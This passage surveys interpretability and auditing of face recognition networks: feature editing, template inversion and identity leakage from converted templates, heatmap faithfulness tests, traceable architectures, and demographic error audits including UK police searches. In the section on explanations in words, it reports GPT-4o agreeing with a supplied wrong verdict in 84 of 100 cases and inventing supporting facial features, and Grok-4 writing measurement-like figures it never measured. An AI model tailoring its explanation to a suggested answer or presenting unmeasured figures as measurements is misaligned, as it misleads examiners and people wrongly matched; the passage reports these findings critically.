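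Rot and colleagues tested the names by editing the named thing out of photographs. Removing baseball caps reduced the average strength of the baseball cap feature from 1.52 to zero, and removing beards had the same effect on "older men, beards". The number of active features usually fell by only about one, which they took as evidence that the edit had switched off only the named feature.

The templates changed much more than that. The average cosine similarity between the original and edited templates was 0.72, an angle of about 44 degrees. For beards it was 0.73. The "older men, beards" feature had a strength of 1.67 in templates with a length of about 22. If its direction has length one, as is usual, removing it alone could turn the template by no more than about 4 degrees. Most of the change must therefore have come from other features that changed strength or replaced one another while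 their number stayed the same. Some may describe the chin that the beard had covered, and some may reflect flaws in the editing. The experiment supports the features' names, but it does not show that each feature works separately from the others. The edited faces still matched the originals at the networks' thresholds of 0.20 and 0.25.

### Finding and editing a feature called "bald"

In *SCOUT*, Todorov, Rot and colleagues (2026) replaced the human examiners with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions that can score how well a photograph fits a phrase. Their autoencoder has 8,192 features, of which 32 on average are active for one face. They trained it on about 17 million templates from each of four face recognition networks.

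To find a feature for "bald", the software uses CLIP to pick the 1,024 photographs that best fit phrases such as "hairless head" and the 1,024 that fit them worst. It then looks for features that are active for many photographs in the first group and few in the second. Finally, it takes the 10,000 people who activate a candidate feature most strongly and keeps the feature if CLIP classifies at least 80% of them as bald. The same procedure works for phrases outside the usual lists of attributes. Because someone has to think of each phrase, the method does not show what share of the 8,192 features has a clear meaning.

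The researchers edited templates by adding a feature's direction d, scaled to length one, and restoring the template to length one:

x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖

Todorov and colleagues turned the edited templates back into pictures with a separate network and used CLIP to judge whether the people looked balder. They did for all four face recognition networks, and the effect grew as α increased. The phrases used to find a feature differed from those used to judge the edit, but both steps relied on CLIP, so if CLIP confuses baldness with old age, the same mistake could enter at every step. For four other concepts, a second picture-making network gave changes in the same direction, which makes it less likely that the effect was produced by one such network alone.

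Todorov and colleagues concluded that editing individual features left identity verification essentially unchanged. They set the threshold at a false match rate (FMR) of 1% on LFW, then edited one photograph of each genuine pair, trying every feature in turn at α = 1. Without edits, the false non-match rate (FNMR) was between 0.20% and 0.33%, depending on the network. The worst feature raised it to between 0.63% and 0.73%, an increase of at most 0.50 percentage points.

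That conclusion is too strong, partly because LFW is so easy. An increase from 0.23% to 0.73%, the largest, is a threefold rise in errors, or about 15 more of the 3,000 genuine pairs. The geometry also makes a small increase likely whatever the feature means. In 512 dimensions, two directions picked at random are nearly at right angles. Adding a vector of length one at right angles to both templates in a pair divides their score by √2, so a genuine pair that scored 0.70 would score

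0.70 / √2 ≈ 0.49

which is still well above a threshold as lenient as an FMR of 1% requires. Moving the template in a meaningless direction would have much the same effect. The test therefore cannot tell whether "bald" is separate from identity, and it would need a stricter threshold and a comparison with random directions to do so. Todorov and colleagues also do not report the FMR after editing, although a template with "bald" added to it could move closer to bald strangers.

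The shorter description also leaves out a lot. The rebuilt templates had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 to 0.83 with the originals, so the active features account for roughly 59% to 69% of a template's squared length (the square of the similarity). The rest is unnamed and may include some of the differences between similar people. Todorov and colleagues compared their autoencoder with FaceMINT's TopK version, which rebuilt templates with a similarity of almost 1 but needed 200 or 400 active features. They accepted the loss because they wanted a dictionary of features to search and edit rather than an exact copy of the template.

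For an examiner who wants to trace a match, the loss matters. Leaving aside the constant b, the score of two rebuilt templates is

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

With 32 active features in each template, the sum has 1,024 terms. At most 32 of them compare a feature with itself, such as "bald" in one photograph with "bald" in the other. The rest pair different features. Most of these are small because the directions are nearly at right angles, but there are about a thousand of them. The examiner would also have to account for the part of the real score that the rebuilt templates miss. The sum would be easier to read than 512 unnamed products. So far, though, the researchers have used the features to describe and edit templates, and have not shown that the features can explain individual decisions.

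### Turning a template into words and pictures

Other researchers connect face templates to networks that already work with language. Manojlovska, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Face Recognition Templates using Natural Language Descriptions*, matched templates to text descriptions from a fixed list of attributes. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, needed no attribute labels. They ran the same photographs through a face recognition network and CLIP or a similar network, then fitted a single matrix that converts the first network's embedding into the second's. The fit takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor and doesn't require changing either network.

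Users can search a converted gallery with phrases such as "a person wearing eyeglasses". Rubab and colleagues scored such searches from 0 to 1 by how high the right faces ranked. On one collection, converted templates from the best face network scored 0.765, almost the same as CLIP's own embeddings of the photographs (0.767), while templates converted with random weights scored 0.289. Because the conversion is a weighted sum, the attributes must already be present in the template in a simple form.

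The researchers also fed the converted templates to image generators made for CLIP embeddings. The resulting faces matched the originals on seven attributes, including gender, beard and baldness, 76% to 83% of the time, compared with about 60% when the templates were converted with random weights or left unconverted. The generated faces did not preserve identity, as measured by a face recognition network. Their similarity to the originals was between 0.04 and 0.16, close to the 0.08 between two strangers, while two real photographs of one person averaged about 0.5. Arc2Face, a generator built specifically for face embeddings, reached 0.24 to 0.28.

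Rubab and colleagues attribute this to the generators, because even CLIP's own embeddings produced faces that scored only 0.10 to 0.17. In any case, a generated picture is weak evidence about any particular detail in the template, because the generator has to draw every wrinkle and strand of hair and fills in missing details with typical ones.

Comparing converted templates with a list of 500 celebrity names recovered more identity information. This method picked the right name for 63% of photographs with a transformer-based face network and 17% with a convolutional ArcFace network, compared with 0.2% for guessing. It works only for people who appeared in CLIP's web training data. On LFW, the success rate was 12% for people with one photograph in the collection and 95% for those with more than 50.

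A stolen gallery of templates therefore reveals more than one might expect from a list of unnamed numbers. Jain and colleagues count face reconstruction and the leaking of demographic information among the main security problems of biometric systems. Earlier attacks usually required training a special network against each face recognition system. The conversion by Rubab and colleagues needs only public networks and photographs that the attacker can run through both those networks and the target system.

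### What older templates reveal

Eigenface templates are much easier to turn back into pictures than deep embeddings are. Adding up the eigenfaces, weighted by the template's values, gives the best approximation the template allows, and no generator invents detail. Hill and colleagues recount that researchers also used such templates to study the gender, race and identity information in face images. Reading attributes from a template is therefore older than deep learning. So is learning a direction for an attribute, which Belhumeur and colleagues did for glasses in 1997.

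A local binary pattern template is harder to turn into a picture, because many different pictures share the same counts. A classifier could still read attributes from it by combining thousands of counts, even though single counts were poor at recognising them. A moustache or a glasses frame, for example, adds edges to particular windows.

The LBP formula ignores a picture's overall brightness, so no classifier can recover that brightness from the template. A failed probe of a learned embedding does not give the same certainty, because a better classifier might succeed.

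## Tests of methods that explain a single match

An examiner looking at a match wants to know what produced that one score. With a deep network, the usual tool is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method estimates which parts of the two photographs were responsible for the score after the network has computed it. The output is normally a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the most influential pixels. A heatmap can look sensible without showing what the network used. People expect eyes and noses to matter, so software that always highlighted the middle of the face would look convincing even if it never used the network.

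### Making a heatmap by masking

*Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023) describes a masking method called CorrRISE. To compare photographs A and B, the software makes 500 random masks, each with ten squares of 30 × 30 pixels that darken the pixels beneath them by a random amount. It applies each mask to A, runs the darkened photograph through the network and records its similarity to the unaltered B. At each pixel, it then correlates the 500 similarity scores with the 500 mask values.

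Suppose four masks let through 100%, 100%, 20% and 20% of the light at a pixel on the nose, and the scores are 0.62, 0.58, 0.41 and 0.39. The correlation between light and score is 0.99, so the software marks the pixel as similar in both photographs. If the same masks let through 100%, 20%, 100% and 20% at a pixel in the background, the correlation is 0.15. A negative correlation means the score tended to rise when the masks darkened the pixel, so the software marks the pixel as dissimilar. It then repeats the process with the masks on B. Lu and colleagues never mask both photographs at once, because networks tend to match two different people who are covered in the same way.

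Masking needs no access to the network's workings, so an outsider could use it on a commercial product. But it measures how the score changes when a region is covered, which is different from the region's share of the score. If a pair scores 0.6 as long as either the nose or the mouth is visible, and 0.1 when both are covered, covering one region at a time would suggest that neither matters. CorrRISE partly avoids this by covering several places at once, but its values still don't add up to the score, unlike the window subtotals of a local binary pattern comparison.

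### Making a heatmap by tracing gradients

Other methods use the calculation that trains a network, but compute gradients for pixels instead of weights. A pixel's gradient is how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (Huber, Luu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method based on this idea, called xSSAB.

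xSSAB starts from the 512 products that add up to the cosine score. It divides the match threshold by 512, which for a threshold of 0.3 gives about 0.0006, and treats products above that value as arguments for a match and the rest as arguments against. It traces each group back to the pixels separately, ignores whether each effect is upward or downward, and subtracts the second map from the first. This took 0.24 seconds per pair on the researchers' computer. A masking method called xFace, which runs the network 2,260 times per pair, took about 12.5 seconds.

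The split into arguments for and against depends on the embedding's components. This is a weakness, because rotating every embedding changes the components but not the scores. In the earlier two-number example, both products were 0.48 before the rotation, and afterwards they were −0.02 and 0.98. With a threshold of 0.3, each product must reach 0.15 to count as an argument for the match, so xSSAB would draw a map of dissimilar areas only after the rotation.

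Grad-CAM, a popular method from object recognition, traces the gradient back only as far as the network's last grid of features, often 7 × 7 cells, and enlarges that grid to the size of the picture. This assumes that each cell depends on the pixels directly beneath it. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested this by finding which pixels had to change to reduce a cell's response to zero. In a fairly shallow face network, those pixels lay roughly beneath the cell. In networks with 50 and 101 layers, cells in the top row depended mostly on the middle of the face, so an enlarged map can highlight the wrong part of the face.

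Their own method, also called FAME, alters the photograph in 500 steps to lower the match score, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level in 255 per step. The heatmap shows, after blurring, which pixels changed most. Günther had helped develop the procedure years earlier as a way of fooling networks. It is slow, but Zhang and Günther report that using fewer, larger steps makes little difference to the maps.

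### Deletion and insertion scores

The most common test of a heatmap removes the pixels it ranks highest and measures how quickly the network's accuracy falls. If the map has found the pixels the network depends on, accuracy should collapse early, so a low deletion score is good. The insertion test starts from a blank picture and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high score is good. Both scores are areas under a curve of accuracy against the share of pixels changed. Lu and colleagues obtained these results for matching pairs from LFW, using an ArcFace network:

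| Method | How it works | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | gradients, enlarged grid | 50.65 | 65.00 |
| xFace | masking | 35.21 | 79.95 |
| RISE | masking | 34.40 | 81.83 |
| MinPlus | masking | 29.98 | 85.24 |
| CorrRISE | masking | 23.29 | 85.70 |

CorrRISE also led on photographs with large changes in pose and on partly covered faces. However, the test favours masking methods because they rank pixels by the damage that masking does, which is also what the test measures. Zhang and Günther point out that black squares also add sharp edges, which the network may treat as features. Accuracy can therefore fall because of the edges the mask adds as well as the pixels it hides.

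Lu and colleagues also ran a simpler check. When they replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, CorrRISE's maps turned into nonsense. Earlier work on other kinds of image had found that some popular heatmaps barely changed after the weights were randomized, so they could hardly have reflected what the network had learned. CorrRISE passed this test, but a method can pass it and still explain matches poorly.

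Zhang and Günther compared FAME with CorrRISE, two versions of Grad-CAM and another gradient method on faces that were covered, turned or far away. Their scores go no lower than about 50, so they are not comparable with those in the table. On pairs of one frontal and one profile photograph, using the deepest network, FAME and CorrRISE nearly tied, with FAME scoring 55.82 for deletion and 96.24 for insertion, and CorrRISE 56.31 and 96.07. FAME had a clear lead in deletion on frontal pairs, 65.70 to 86.46. On the most distant security-camera pictures, where an investigator might most want an explanation, the test barely separated the five methods, which all scored between 51 and 55 for deletion and between 54 and 60 for insertion.

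### Altered faces with a known answer

Deletion tests have no known answer to compare with, since nobody knows in advance which pixels a network depends on. In *Explainable Face Recognition*, Williford, May and Byrne (2020) created one by using image-generating software to redraw one region of a face at a time, such as the nose, the eyebrows or the cheeks and jaw, in 561 photographs of 95 people.

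Each test uses two photographs of one person, P and M, and altered copies of both, P′ and M′, that share a new feature, such as a different nose. The explanation method receives P, M and M′ and must mark the pixels that make P look more like M than M′. In this example, only the nose differs between M and M′, so the marks should fall there. The software then copies the marked pixels from P′ into P. If the method has found the pixels that matter, the network should now match P to M′. The test also limits how many pixels the method may mark outside the altered region, so it can't pass by marking everything.

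The researchers used an alteration only if the network classified the altered face as a different person. For one network with 101 layers, just 543 of 3,648 tests qualified. Many of the redrawn faces differed too little from the originals to change the network's result.

| Method | Identity switched, 1% of unaltered pixels wrongly marked | Identity switched, 5% wrongly marked | Altered eyebrows only, 1% wrongly marked |
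|---|---|---|---|
| DISE | 43.8% | 81.6% | 72.3% |
| Subtree EBP | 27.4% | 79.2% | 6.5% |
| Excitation backprop (EBP) | 14.3% | 62.6% | 1.0% |
| Contrastive EBP | 13.2% | 45.4% | 4.0% |

Williford and colleagues devised the first two methods. DISE covers two small areas of P at a time, usually around the eyes and nose, and records how much each mask lowers the network's score for M relative to M′. Subtree EBP finds the network's units that most affect this relative score and traces them back to the picture. Subtree EBP failed on eyebrows because the network did not represent them separately from the eyes. Even DISE missed more than half of the altered regions under the strict limit, although the tests included only alterations that clearly affected the network's output.

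The researchers then looked at maps for ordinary photographs. They found no sign that the networks used scars, moles or blemishes, and almost none of the colour fell on the outline of the head. In the study by Towler and colleagues, ears and marks were the features that helped high-performing human examiners most. If the maps are right, the networks of 2020 reached their accuracy without some of the best evidence people can use. But the maps may have missed the networks' use of these features, since a method that confuses eyebrows with eyes could easily overlook a mole.

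Huber and colleagues created a known answer in a different way, by pasting 27 small squares into one photograph of each LFW pair. For genuine pairs, the squares came from a photograph of someone else. For pairs of different people, they came from the other photograph in the pair, which made the two look more alike. An ArcFace network that had made errors on 0.5% of the original pairs wrongly accepted 66.0% of the altered pairs of different people and wrongly rejected 60.6% of the altered genuine pairs.

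The software then restored the original pixels, starting with those that each heatmap marked as responsible for the decision. If the heatmap is good, this should correct the errors quickly. The table gives the area under the error curve, so lower is better.

| Order of restoring pixels | False matches | False non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| xFace, best version for each error | 4.58 | 5.31 |
| xSSAB | 8.34 | 12.64 |
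| Random | 12.96 | 17.01 |

The slow masking method found the pasted squares best. xSSAB beat random guessing but left most of the errors in place for longer. Real mistakes may be harder to explain, because a lookalike's face contains no pasted squares.

### Heatmaps for right and wrong decisions

Williford and colleagues used an altered third picture partly because maps of simple pairs are so alike. Earlier work had found that the area around the eyes and the nose dominates almost every comparison, whoever is in it. Lu and colleagues include maps of two pairs of strangers that ArcFace wrongly matched. The colour lies on the nose and mouth, which are also among the usual regions for a correct match. It is fainter than for genuine pairs, but an examiner would notice this only by knowing how strong the colour normally is, and the score already gives much the same information.

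Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) reviewed the wider literature on image recognition in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* and concluded that post-hoc methods often produce similar heatmaps for correct and incorrect predictions. This makes the heatmaps less useful for catching false matches.

Maps can differ between people and networks, however. Borsukiewicz, Klein and Samhi (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, made gradient maps for 1,000 people with nine networks. The nose area contained 19% to 30% of the most important pixels, depending on the network. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between maps was 0.32 to 0.57 for two photographs of one person and 0.04 to 0.13 for different people. Part of this gap may come from the method, since they lined up each person's photographs with one another before comparing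 them.

Covering the 1% of pixels that these maps ranked highest lowered the similarity score by 0.115 on average, four times as much as covering random places. The maps therefore contain information about the networks. But a drop of that size may not change the decision, because a genuine pair that scored 0.5 would still clear a threshold of 0.3.

### Networks built to be traceable

Designers can also build the network so that its score divides by region of the face. Yin, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Interpretable Face Recognition*, trained a network whose template has 320 numbers, each tied to one part of the face. Each number is the average of a 24 × 24 map of responses in which all but the 24 strongest cells are set to zero. One extra term in the loss penalises maps that respond in the same places. Another penalises changes in 260 of the 320 numbers when a small rectangle covers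 part of a training face. Covering the mouth should then affect only the few numbers tied to the mouth.

The pictures were 96 pixels wide. In an ordinary network of the same design, the average peaks of the 320 maps lay near the centre of the picture, about 7 pixels from their common midpoint. In the new network, they lay about 19 pixels from their midpoint. Individual peaks still moved by about 13 pixels from one photograph to the next.

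Accuracy did not fall. On IJB-A, a set of difficult everyday photographs, the small network accepted 60.2% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%, compared with 49.0% for the ordinary version. Some of the gain came from the covered training pictures, since adding them to the ordinary version's training raised its score to 56.6%. A larger network improved only from 86.0% to 87.9%, which is within the normal variation between test runs. When part of each test face was covered, the larger network's lead widened, with 87.5% against 80.9% for the ordinary version.

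xCos, which Lin and colleagues published in 2021, keeps a grid of features instead of one embedding for the whole face. For each grid position, it calculates the cosine between the two photographs, multiplies it by a learned weight and adds up the results. An examiner can read off how much each position contributed. But Ozturk and colleagues note that every position can still draw on the entire picture. A high value in the chin's position may therefore reflect the eyes.

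Huber and colleagues applied their pasted-squares test to xCos. Restoring pixels according to its map of local similarities corrected errors more slowly than restoring them at random, scoring 15.28 for false matches and 18.74 for false non-matches. The map of learned weights did better, at 9.27 and 11.60. The xCos calculation can be traced to positions on the grid, but those positions do not reliably correspond to places on the face.

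### Adding up separate patches

Ozturk and colleagues closed that gap with RRFNet, which cuts each face into patches and processes each one separately, so the chin can't affect the features of an eye patch. One version uses 33 overlapping patches of 28 × 28 pixels from a 112 × 112 image, and the other uses five patches of 56 × 56.

For each patch i of photograph A, the network produces a list of 512 numbers, fᵢ. The template F is the average of these lists over the K patches. Because the score is the cosine between two averages, it can be multiplied out:

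score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (fᵢᴬ · fⱼᴮ) / (K² ‖Fᴬ‖ ‖Fᴮ‖)

The numerator has one product for each pair of patches, and the denominator is the same for all of them. Suppose each face has only two patches, eyes and mouth, with two numbers each:

| | Eyes | Mouth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Photograph B | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, 3) |

Both sums have length 5, so the denominator is 25 once the factors of K cancel. The four products are 7 for eyes with eyes, 4 for A's eyes with B's mouth, 6 for A's mouth with B's eyes and 7 for mouth with mouth. The score is

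0.28 + 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.96

A map drawn on photograph A can assign 0.28 + 0.16 = 0.44 to the eyes and 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52 to the mouth. These shares add up exactly to the score, 0.96. They are not completely independent, because a different mouth would also change the denominator and therefore the eyes' share.

In this example, 0.40 of the score comes from pairing eyes with mouths. Joint Bayesian had the same kind of mixed terms. They are useful here because when a head turns, the patch that held the cheek in one photograph may hold the nose in the other. A patch's closest counterpart lay in the same position 46% of the time in genuine pairs of everyday photographs from LFW, but only 20% of the time in frontal-profile pairs. Ozturk and colleagues also tried comparing only patches in the same position, using separate networks and fitted weights. With 28 × 28 patches, that version classified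 96.99% of frontal-profile pairs correctly, compared with 99.30% for RRFNet.

The next table compares RRFNet with a standard ArcFace network. The researchers trained all three networks on the same 4 million photographs, using a 100-layer design and the same loss.

| Test collection | Main difficulty | Standard network | 28 × 28 patches | 56 × 56 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | everyday variation | 99.82% | 99.77% | 99.75% |
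| CFP-FP | frontal against profile | 99.27% | 99.30% | 99.37% |
| CPLFW | pose | 94.50% | 94.57% | 94.98% |
| AgeDB | age | 98.02% | 98.02% | 98.03% |
| CALFW | age | 95.98% | 96.02% | 95.97% |
| Eclipse | lighting | 84.35% | 83.37% | 84.28% |
| Hadrian | facial hair | 93.70% | 94.47% | 95.80% |
| Average | | 95.09% | 95.07% | 95.46% |

Most of the differences are too small to mean much. The smaller patches lost about a point under changing light, and the larger ones gained two points when people grew or shaved off beards. Hiding 40% of the patches during training raised the average for 56 × 56 patches to 95.69%. Training took 81 hours for the small patches and 49 for the large ones, compared with 17 for the standard network.

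These results weaken the argument that face recognition has to be untraceable to be accurate. But the tests all measure plain accuracy on pairs of images, on which strong systems score about the same. Traceable systems might still be less accurate when searching through millions of people.

Ozturk and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, using the similarity score instead of accuracy. They report the results on a scale from 0 to 1, along with running times for one pair on an ordinary processor.

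| Method | Deletion, LFW | Insertion, LFW | Deletion, CFP-FP | Insertion, CFP-FP | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.11 s |
| xSSAB | 0.481 | 0.660 | 0.476 | 0.588 | 0.52 s |
| xFace | 0.282 | 0.787 | 0.262 | 0.805 | 61 s |
| xCos | 0.250 | 0.647 | 0.354 | 0.532 | 0.09 s |
| RRFNet, 28 × 28 | 0.199 | 0.822 | 0.166 | 0.852 | 0.29 s |
| RRFNet, 56 × 56 | 0.223 | 0.819 | 0.208 | 0.829 | 0.21 s |

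RRFNet did best on both collections. xSSAB's maps were no better than random ones for insertion, and xCos did worse than random. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the first three rows explain a standard ArcFace network, while xCos and RRFNet each explain their own. A network that reacts strongly to missing pixels gets a better deletion score with any map. The main evidence that RRFNet's explanations are faithful is its formula, because the system computed the score from the shares.

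An RRFNet map shows where two faces are similar but not what is similar there. If the patch around the left eye contributes a large share, the cause could be the shape of the eyelid, the eyebrow or the rim of a pair of glasses. The 512 numbers that describe the patch don't correspond to named features, and the network's processing within the patch is as hard to follow as any other network's. An examiner could learn about as much from the 49 window subtotals of a local binary pattern match, but RRFNet is far more accurate.

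### Explanations in words

Since 2023, users have also been able to give two photographs to a general AI model that accepts images and text, and ask why they match. The answer refers to features anyone can understand, such as the jawline or the bridge of the nose. But the model has no access to the face recognition network's embeddings, so its answer can describe the photographs but not how the network computed the score.

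Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models*, tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o responds when a face recognition network is wrong. They chose 200 pairs of photographs from LFW, half of which the network AdaFace had judged correctly and half incorrectly. They gave each pair to GPT-4o three times. The first request stated AdaFace's score and verdict and asked GPT-4o to explain why the verdict was right. The second gave only a score from "a face recognition model" and asked for an explanation. The third asked whether the photographs showed the same person. The table gives the number of pairs GPT-4o answered correctly.

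| AdaFace's decision | Told the score and verdict | Told the score | Told neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine pair wrongly rejected | 10 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Strangers wrongly accepted | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

GPT-4o judged all 200 pairs correctly when the prompt did not suggest an answer. When the prompt included AdaFace's wrong verdict, it agreed in 84 of 100 cases. For one pair of photographs of different people, its explanation of the supposed match cited eye spacing, nose shape and lip proportions. When asked neutrally about the same photographs, it cited eye spacing again, along with the jawline, brows and nose width, as evidence that they showed different people.

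Sony and colleagues see the detailed answers as a sign that such models can help to explain face recognition. Their results support using a general model for an independent second opinion, if it is asked before being told AdaFace's decision. The answers are unreliable as explanations of AdaFace's decisions, because they changed with the wording of the question while AdaFace's computation stayed the same. The perfect score may also overstate GPT-4o's ability, because LFW shows public figures and some of AdaFace's errors came from badly cropped pictures.

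The models did less well on harder material, which paired security-camera faces with portraits from the IJB-S collection. The test used the 4,000 pairs that were hardest for AdaFace, half of which showed the same person. GPT-4o got 74.5% right, or 78.8% of the pairs it answered, and xAI's Grok-4 got 58.6%. AdaFace got 42.0%, but that comparison means little because the pairs of strangers were chosen from those AdaFace had wrongly accepted. On a broader sample of about 24,500 pairs, combining either model's score with AdaFace's did not improve accuracy.

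Grok-4's explanations contained many figures. For one pair, it gave the ratio of nose width to height as about 0.55 in one photograph and 0.65 in the other, and described a smirk as 10% higher on one side. Such figures look like measurements, but a language model can write them without measuring anything. Even when Kleinberg placed landmarks by hand on good photographs, the uncertainty was about 5%.

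*VerLM* (2026) introduces a model trained to decide whether two faces match and to describe their differences. A language model wrote the training descriptions from another model's captions of the photographs, and human annotators checked them. This procedure teaches the face-matching model to write descriptions that people accept as accurate, but it does not ensure that the model's decision depends on the differences it lists.

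*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) combines several general models. Two of them give a similarity score and a written justification for each pair of photographs, and a third makes the final decision from some mixture of the scores, justifications and photographs. The paper reports that different models can offer complementary justifications, which could give an examiner more features to check. But reasons collected from several models are even further from describing a single computation.

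A verbal explanation can be tested for faithfulness in much the same way as a heatmap. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) automated such a test for questions about ordinary pictures. Their software finds the objects and properties cited in a model's explanation, edits them in the picture and asks the question again. If the explanation is faithful, these edits should change the answer or at least the explanation. Across 120 questions and several models, they found substantial gaps in faithfulness. An equivalent test for faces would redraw the nose whenever a model's explanation cites it, as Williford and colleagues did for heatmaps.

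### Effects on people's decisions

None of the heatmap tests above measured whether a map helps people compare faces. Zhang and Günther leave the use of their maps by people to future work. Some evidence comes from a related task. *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024) describes an experiment with software that reads facial expressions to judge when a user needs a hint. Users who were also told why a hint had appeared reported considerably more trust in the system and accepted significantly more of its hints than users who were not.

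An explanation that increases trust in a match helps only if the match is correct. The dangerous case in face recognition is a false match between two people who look alike, and a map that highlights their similar noses could make that match more persuasive. An experiment would have to include such pairs and count how often examiners reject them with and without the explanation. Asking examiners whether the explanation helped would not be enough, because most people who took short courses in comparing faces wrongly believed they had improved.

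## Audits, police reviews and court cases

An auditor can measure how often face recognition software errs, and for whom, by running labelled photographs through it and counting the mistakes, without reading any templates. A defendant who wants to know why the software matched him needs the records of the search, and perhaps the software itself.

### Error rates by demographic group

Face recognition was less accurate for some demographic groups even before deep learning. In *Face Recognition Performance*, Klare, Burge and colleagues (2012) tested six systems on mugshots from Pinellas County, Florida. Three were commercial products. Two used fixed formulas, one local binary patterns (LBP) and the other Gabor filters, with no training on photographs of faces. The researchers could train the sixth. The commercial products and the fixed formulas all did worse on women than on men, on Black people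 than on white or Hispanic people, and on people aged 18 to 30 than on older people.

The two fixed formulas had no training photographs, so unbalanced training data cannot explain the gap in their accuracy. Make-up, hair and the way cameras expose darker skin are possible causes, but the experiment could not separate them. Training did affect the sixth system, which became more accurate on a race or age group when the researchers trained it only on that group. Training it on equal numbers from every group gave consistently high accuracy for all of them.

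*An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) had already suggested that where an algorithm is developed affects which faces it recognizes best. The study combined the scores of Western algorithms in a 2006 NIST test and, separately, those of East Asian algorithms. At low false match rates, the Western combination was more accurate on white faces and the East Asian combination was more accurate on East Asian faces.

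By 2019, when deep networks had taken over, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka at NIST had tested 189 algorithms on 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. False non-match rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, but false match rates differed by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. On photographs from applications, such as those for visas, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates on East Asian faces, repeating the pattern found in 2011. A few of the most accurate search algorithms showed no measurable gap in false matches, so learned features do not have to produce one.

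A low overall error rate can hide such differences, as CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, points out in *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) about an Australian police trial that scanned 905,117 faces. The gaps have not closed. The top-performing system of March 2025 produced 358 times as many false matches among women over 65 from West Africa as among men aged 35 to 50 from Eastern Europe, according to a Federation of American Scientists figure quoted in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026).

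This figure does not show that the gap has grown since 2012, because the two studies measured it differently. Klare and colleagues tested each group separately and compared the share of genuine pairs accepted at the same false match rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold. NIST applies one threshold to everybody, as an operator would, and compares the false match rates. Ratios between those rates also depend heavily on how strict the threshold is. Suppose the similarity scores between strangers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average score is 0 in group A and 0.1 in group B. Group B's false match rate is then about 17 times group A's at a threshold of 0.3, and about 43 times at a threshold of 0.4.

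| Threshold | False match rate, group A | False match rate, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 44 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 110 |

Each group's scores stay the same from row to row. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer in both groups but increases the ratio between the groups' false match rates. Better features let operators use stricter thresholds, so this ratio can rise over the years even as false matches become rarer in every group. Most of the remaining false matches are still in group B.

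The templates did not show that LBP worked less well for women and Black people. Anyone could read the formula, but it contains nothing about sex or race, and only counting errors revealed the gaps.

### The UK police database

British police forces can search the custody photographs in the Police National Database with face recognition software from Cognitec, a German company. Klare and colleagues tested an earlier version of the software, along with two other commercial products.

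In December 2025 the government published tests of this software by the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. The Guardian reported that, at one setting, searches for people who were not in the gallery returned a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The newspaper also reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the change after forces complained. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

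Engineers could have explained this problem without interpreting the embeddings. Strangers in some groups received higher similarity scores, and the threshold was too low to exclude them. Official secrecy made the problem worse. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, learned of the bias only the week before it commented. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the regulator, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

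The official *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reports that the police reissued their training and guidance to users. The government also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to investigate. In November 2026 the inspectors reported on retrospective searches, which compare a face from existing footage with a database. According to CaraComp's summary of their findings, police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Some officers relied on a possible match without enough other checks. Forces did not always log their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why. They also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

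The 74% figure counts candidates, whether or not they were the right person. A search with a lenient threshold and a gallery of millions will often return a face even when the culprit has never been in custody. Identifying the right person therefore depends mostly on the human check. The failures the inspectors found were mostly in that check and in its records, which a system with fully named features would also have needed.

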